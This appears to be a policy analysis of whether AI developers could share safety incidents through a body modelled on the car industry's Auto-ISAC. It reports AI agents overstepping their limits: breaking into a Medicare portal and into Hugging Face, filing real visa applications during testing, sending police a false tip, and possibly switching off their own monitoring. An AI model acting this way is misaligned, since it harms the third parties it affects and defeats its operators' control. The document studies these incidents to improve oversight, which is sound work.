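The bill would go further than the 2015 Act by letting companies agree to delay training or releasing a model in order to reduce a listed risk, provided they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove it had acted in good faith and for almost no other purpose. It would also need internal controls to stop its staff from using the information for anything else.

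Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not passed an exemption by early December.

Developers disagree about how much they need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company didn't need one to work with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. But a Google executive welcomed the bill for giving the industry "clear rules of the road", in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026).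 Meserole's account of the Forum's caution over distillation is the most direct evidence that antitrust law is discouraging some coordination.

The disagreement may arise partly because people have different activities in mind. A technical warning about a jailbreak carries little antitrust risk, for the same reasons as a warning about a faulty telematics unit. An agreement to postpone a product directly limits competition, so companies have much more reason to want a law that permits it.

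### One group's antitrust rules

Some safeguards don't need a new law. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI technology, has written competition guidelines for its members. Under the guidelines, its steering committee should adopt an agenda before each meeting, keep to it and take minutes. Anyone who thinks the conversation has become improper should withdraw and consult a lawyer.

The guidelines also list information that members should not exchange, starting with "current or future vehicle, feature, service, or component price". The list was probably adapted from a car industry document, since the AI Alliance doesn't sell vehicles. Most of the list still makes sense for AI, including the bans on discussing profit margins and unreleased products.

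Other rules would make it harder to share incidents. The list of sensitive topics includes research projects and proprietary technology, which a developer might have to mention to explain why an unreleased model misbehaved. The guidelines also say that discussions should be non-confidential and, in principle, open to others. That suits a group working on open technology, but a developer could hardly use such a meeting to warn rivals about a jailbreak that nobody had fixed yet.

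## Which parts of the Auto-ISAC design suit AI developers

Auto-ISAC's system for receiving, checking and forwarding reports would probably work for AI developers with few changes. Its rules on anonymity, future products and government access fit less well, because there are few leading developers and many of their incidents involve their own unreleased models.

### Who has proposed an ISAC for AI

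*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that developers could share some information about capabilities only with trusted parties, and offered ISACs as a rough analogy. It left open whether such sharing should cover code, research papers or informal notes.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed case in *AI Security Priorities*. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure, and information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They suggest an AI-focused ISAC or something similar, which would handle near misses and AI-specific failures as well as attacks. They write that when one organisation discovers a failure, the others often don't learn of it until it happens again. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security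 assessments to AI developers, but they don't list a sharing body among the recommendations that match its business.

*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes as members five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four cloud operators, and four US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. It also recommends that the Department of Homeland Security declare that companies may share information about attacks such as data poisoning without antitrust risk. That declaration wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so full protection would probably take an act of Congress.

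A third proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near misses, and cites NASA's aviation reporting system as a precedent. No single company or part of the industry would control the exchange's findings. The paper names Cisco, NVIDIA and Hugging Face among its contributors, but none of the leading developers, whose incident reports the exchange would need most.

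Critics mostly object to creating a new body. IT-ISAC and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum both prefer existing channels. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a body with a vague mandate can send members too many low-value reports or never get information to the people who need it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees value in a central body but expects deeper technical exchange when developers deal with each other directly. That is plausible for working out why a model misbehaved, which may take engineers from both companies several days.

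### The easier features

| Feature of Auto-ISAC | For copying it | Against copying it | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check and rewrite each report | They can remove commercial details before rivals see them | Few people understand both machine learning and security | Good, if it can hire them |
| Colour labels limit how far a report travels | Security teams already use them | A label can't make a rival's researchers forget a training method | Good for handling documents, weak for protecting secrets |
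| Engineers from rival companies meet in working groups | They can look for a common cause | They may stray into product plans | Good, with an agenda and a lawyer present |
| A shared catalogue of attack methods | Companies can compare incidents without describing their systems | It assumes there is an attacker | Good, once it also covers models acting by themselves |
| Outsiders can send in findings | Outsiders discover many AI incidents | Staff have to weed out mistaken reports | Very good |
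| Members need not contribute | Companies join more readily | They can take warnings and give none | Poor |

AI developers could do better than Auto-ISAC on the last point. MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), organisations that submit an incident get access in return to anonymised data about others' incidents. Gekker and colleagues likewise suggest tying reporting requirements to the benefits of membership.

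Such a rule is awkward for carmakers, because a company that reports nothing may have found nothing. That excuse is less believable from a leading AI developer. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Many may prove trivial, but a developer with a large number of agents and nothing to report probably isn't looking. Expulsion would be a clumsy penalty, though, because expelling one of five developers would leave each of the others with three possible sources instead of four.

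Outsiders matter more for AI than they do for cars. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of recent incidents not only from developers but also from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that agents had broken into. Auto-ISAC does not admit researchers or agencies as members. An AI version could keep that rule so that developers speak freely, but it should make it easy for evaluators to submit findings and receive alerts relevant to their tests.

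### Five developers can hardly be anonymous

When Auto-ISAC's only members were its fourteen founders, an outsider guessing at random who had sent an anonymous report would have been right one time in fourteen. In a group of five leading AI developers, the same guess would be right one time in five, even if the outsider hadn't read the report. A rival in the group would be right one time in four, because it can rule itself out.

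Details in a report can make its sender much easier to identify. Suppose a report mentions the kind of task a model was doing, and this detail fits the true sender eight times as well as it fits any other company. If there are *n* possible senders, and all of them seemed equally likely beforehand, a reader can name the right one with probability 8 ÷ (8 + *n* − 1). The eight is invented, but any detail that fits the sender better than it fits the other companies has the same kind of effect.

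| Members | Possible senders, from a rival's viewpoint | Chance of naming the sender without any detail | Chance after one telling detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 AI developers | 4 | 25% | 73% |
| 14 carmakers | 13 | 8% | 40% |
| 80 companies | 79 | 1% | 9% |

The companies wouldn't be equally likely suspects. OpenAI has published more cases of its agents misbehaving than anyone else is known to have, so many readers would guess OpenAI first. If they were wrong, OpenAI would take the blame for a rival's incident and might deny it publicly. Each company's denial would leave one fewer suspect, and after three denials only two would remain.

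Wider membership, the last row in the table, helps hide who sent a report only for some incidents. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, the report could come from the victim, the cloud operator or an evaluator, so admitting all of them gives the developer some anonymity. If a very capable model switches off its monitoring during training, readers know that only a handful of companies could have such a model, so the other 75 members don't make the developer any harder to identify. More members also mean more people who could leak the report.

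A trusted intermediary could also hold a report for up to, say, two weeks while its staff asked every developer whether it had seen something similar. If three had, one alert could describe all three cases. Readers would learn that most of the industry had the problem but not which company's agent did what, and a shared embarrassment is easier to admit to. Waiting would not help if only one developer had had the incident, so urgent warnings would still have to go out at once.

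Anonymity may not bring in many reports. When an outside evaluator offered developers anonymity in early 2026, they shared only two incidents beyond those already public. An AI sharing body should probably keep Auto-ISAC's default of removing names, but tell members that rivals may still guess who sent a report. Members would then rely more on limits on how recipients may use a report. The Forum's agreement already sets such limits.

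### Incidents involving unreleased models

Auto-ISAC forbids members to discuss future product plans. An AI developer that applied this rule strictly could not share some of the most useful cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them.

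A short summary would have been enough to warn rivals that an agent may look for the real version of a website when the practice version breaks. They could then have blocked access to the real site or tested for the same behaviour, without knowing the model's name, size or release date, or how Anthropic had trained it.

Summaries work less well when the cause of a problem lies in training. Suppose a developer discovers that rewarding a model for finishing long tasks has also taught it to get around obstacles, including security controls. A warning is nearly useless if it leaves out the reward, but including it reveals part of a method that may have cost a great deal to develop. Rivals may be more interested in using that method to make their own models better at long tasks than in the safety lesson.

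It makes sense for a developer to share the behaviour and the failed control within days, and to delay only the training details until the model is on sale. Holding back the whole report until then would protect the product plan, and Auto-ISAC has a precedent in the best-practice guides that it released to wider audiences in stages. But Gekker and colleagues point out that AI changes fast enough for a vulnerability to become irrelevant within months. A warning delayed until release might reach rivals after they had already had the problem.

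If three developers each described their training in confidence to the same neutral analyst, the analyst might notice a common factor that none of them could see alone, and could describe it to all three in general terms. But the analyst's files would then contain secrets from every leading developer. Gekker and colleagues want strong security for any sharing system, because a break-in could increase the risks the system was meant to reduce. An analyst who read the records at each developer's offices and took away only conclusions would be a less tempting target.

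None of these arrangements can keep a capability secret when the capability is what's being reported. A developer that reports its agent breaking into a well-defended network also tells its rivals that its next model can do so, and roughly when it gained the ability. The Forum's members have accepted some loss of secrecy by agreeing to share capabilities of concern. That seems worth it for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, but a developer would reasonably leave ordinary commercial abilities out of its reports.

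### When the developer's own model is to blame

Carmakers worry about a common enemy, and a hacked carmaker can at least point to the criminals who did it.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA gave a name to incidents without such an enemy. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so compromises the limits its operator had set. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. If a criminal tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies don't treat the result as primarily a control incident.

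Writers on AI incidents tend to concentrate on either attacks on AI or harms that AI causes. *AI Integrity* is mainly about attacks, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers only harms. A sharing body modelled closely on Auto-ISAC would handle attacks well but might never receive reports of control incidents unless its rules explicitly named them.

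Developers might not volunteer reports of control incidents, mainly because they could be blamed for them. The developer built the agent, gave it the task and was supposed to be watching it. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Carmakers face a similar problem with recalls, but they can share a good deal of information about outside attackers that doesn't incriminate them. Everything a developer could share about a control incident may be incriminating.

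However, secrecy is less useful for AI control incidents. A carmaker's warning about an unrepaired flaw could help criminals if it leaked, but a description of how an agent strayed from its task usually doesn't help attackers once any organisation the agent broke into has fixed the weakness it used. Developers could therefore publish most control incidents fairly soon. Keeping them in a closed forum would mainly protect the developers' own reputation and legal position.

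AI developers also have some selfish reason to help one another. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), one of OpenAI's agents breached a Medicare data portal in Australia, which gave the government there more grounds for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. That law would presumably bind OpenAI's rivals too. But a rival might also win customers by looking safer than OpenAI, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

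### What developers share instead of suppliers

Carmakers can use one another's warnings largely because they buy the same parts. AI developers mostly train their own models, so a flaw in one company's model will not necessarily appear in another's.

Their models nevertheless misbehave in similar ways. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Two companies' models in one institute's tests is a small sample, and the institute's test setup could have caused the behavior in both. That would be worth knowing too, because developers who use the same evaluators or test tasks would be exposed to the same mistake.

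Other likely common causes are similar training methods, overlapping training data from the internet, open-source software and the few large cloud operators. Several companies could train their models on the same poisoned data from a popular website, for instance. *AI Integrity* has good reason to include the cloud operators, since they may notice an agent attacking from their machines before its developer does. Cloud operators resemble the telematics supplier in the invented example, which knew all four of its customers when they did not know about one another.

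Carmakers and AI developers differ in how they repair a shared flaw. One supplier's fix could protect four carmakers, but each AI developer has to retrain or restrict its own model. The most useful thing to send a rival is therefore a test that shows whether its model fails in the same way. Under the Linux Foundation's proposal, the exchange could publish reusable tests and rules for detecting known failures. Auto-ISAC's alerts would need a similar addition to suit AI developers.

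### A member's veto or a duty to report

Government agencies can see what a member submits to Auto-ISAC only if that member agrees. The argument for giving AI developers the same veto is that they would submit less without it, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

The veto does little harm in the car industry, because carmakers must report safety defects to NHTSA anyway. AI developers have no equally broad duty. GovAI reports that when OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold in the state's law. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require developers to share the lessons with one another. If AI developers copied the veto without a similar reporting duty, governments might learn of very few incidents.

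There are several proposals for filling the gap:

- GovAI would make developers report near misses, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The most serious would get an independent investigation. To encourage candour, it would test a safe harbour, meaning some legal protection for companies that report early.
- *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would also make reporting a legal duty, but only for incidents after a model's deployment. That would miss the visa applications, which a model filed during testing.
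- The Federation of American Scientists describes a confidential reporting hub that a federal agency would run, with only government bodies able to see sensitive specifications.
- CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* favours a safety board that would investigate significant incidents and feed its findings back to developers and policymakers.

The US government has meanwhile moved towards having developers report incidents to it faster. In October 2026, according to Hoefer, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. The three agencies' guidance from the same month is voluntary, and its headings on reporting cover affected parties, government and the public, but not rival developers. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed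 sharing incident information as one of the activities for future work.

A duty to report and a private forum can coexist, as they do for carmakers. A developer would send the government a short factual notice of any serious incident or near miss, and could still discuss causes with its rivals in confidence. The Forum's objection applies mainly if joining the forum creates the duty. If every developer has the duty anyway, none can avoid it by staying out.

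The veto needs one firm exception for incidents that have affected a person or organisation outside the industry, who should hear about it whether or not the developer agrees. Carmakers seldom face this question because they mostly report flaws that nobody has exploited yet, whereas an AI developer may be reporting that its agent has already broken into somebody's computers.

### The Medicare portal breach

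The Australian case shows what such a body could and couldn't have changed. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. (Some accounts say 18 June, probably because of the time difference.) The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information.

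Most of these dates come from documents that a minister released to the Australian parliament in November, as Information Age reported. The date of the first press coverage comes from articles cited in Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
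| 12 August (or earlier) | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |
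| 24 September | The press is reporting it | 97 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 101 |

Suppose OpenAI and its main rivals had belonged to a body run on Auto-ISAC's rules, and OpenAI had sent it a report on 12 August. The staff would have removed OpenAI's name, asked for the relevant records and checked whether other developers had seen anything similar. On 19 August, they would have sent an AMBER alert to all members.

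The alert says that an agent with an ordinary research task failed to get non-public data from one health body, then tried another and got in. It adds that the developer noticed only weeks later, when it searched its old records. Rivals learn this 36 days before the first press reports, and they can act on it without knowing how the agent got in. They can check whether their own agents give up when a website refuses them access, and start searching their own records.

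At least one rival, Anthropic, might have benefited. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. An alert in August might have led Anthropic to look sooner, although it may already have been looking, and a search for break-ins might not have turned up a message to the police. Some of the visa applications also date from August, but an alert on the 19th may have come too late to stop them.

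OpenAI would probably have withheld the model's name, how far it was from release, how the company had trained it and why it was running without the usual safeguards. Rivals could manage without most of that, but they would need to know about the missing safeguards, because a developer whose test agents always have them might wrongly conclude that it had nothing to worry about. The staff would also have left out the portal's name until the agency had repaired it. OpenAI's name might not have stayed secret for long. The review that uncovered the breach followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, so rivals who knew about the break-in would have suspected OpenAI first.

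Under Auto-ISAC's rules, however, the staff could not have told the Australian government anything without OpenAI's consent. So OpenAI's four main rivals might have known about the breach three weeks before the breached agency did.

An exception for affected parties would have allowed the staff to call Services Australia in mid-August. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 6 October the company conceded that it had botched the handling, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum is right that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if regulators expect a full analysis. A two-line warning that something has got into a server, with details to follow, avoids that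 problem.

Even so, a sharing scheme could have shortened only part of the 83-day delay between the breach and the email. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the incident, and a member can't share an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened during internal training and evaluation, so better monitoring of those runs would have shortened the delay more than any forum.

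Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The news then took nine days to get from that inbox to the prime minister's office. A sharing body could have helped by keeping an up-to-date list of whom to call in each government.
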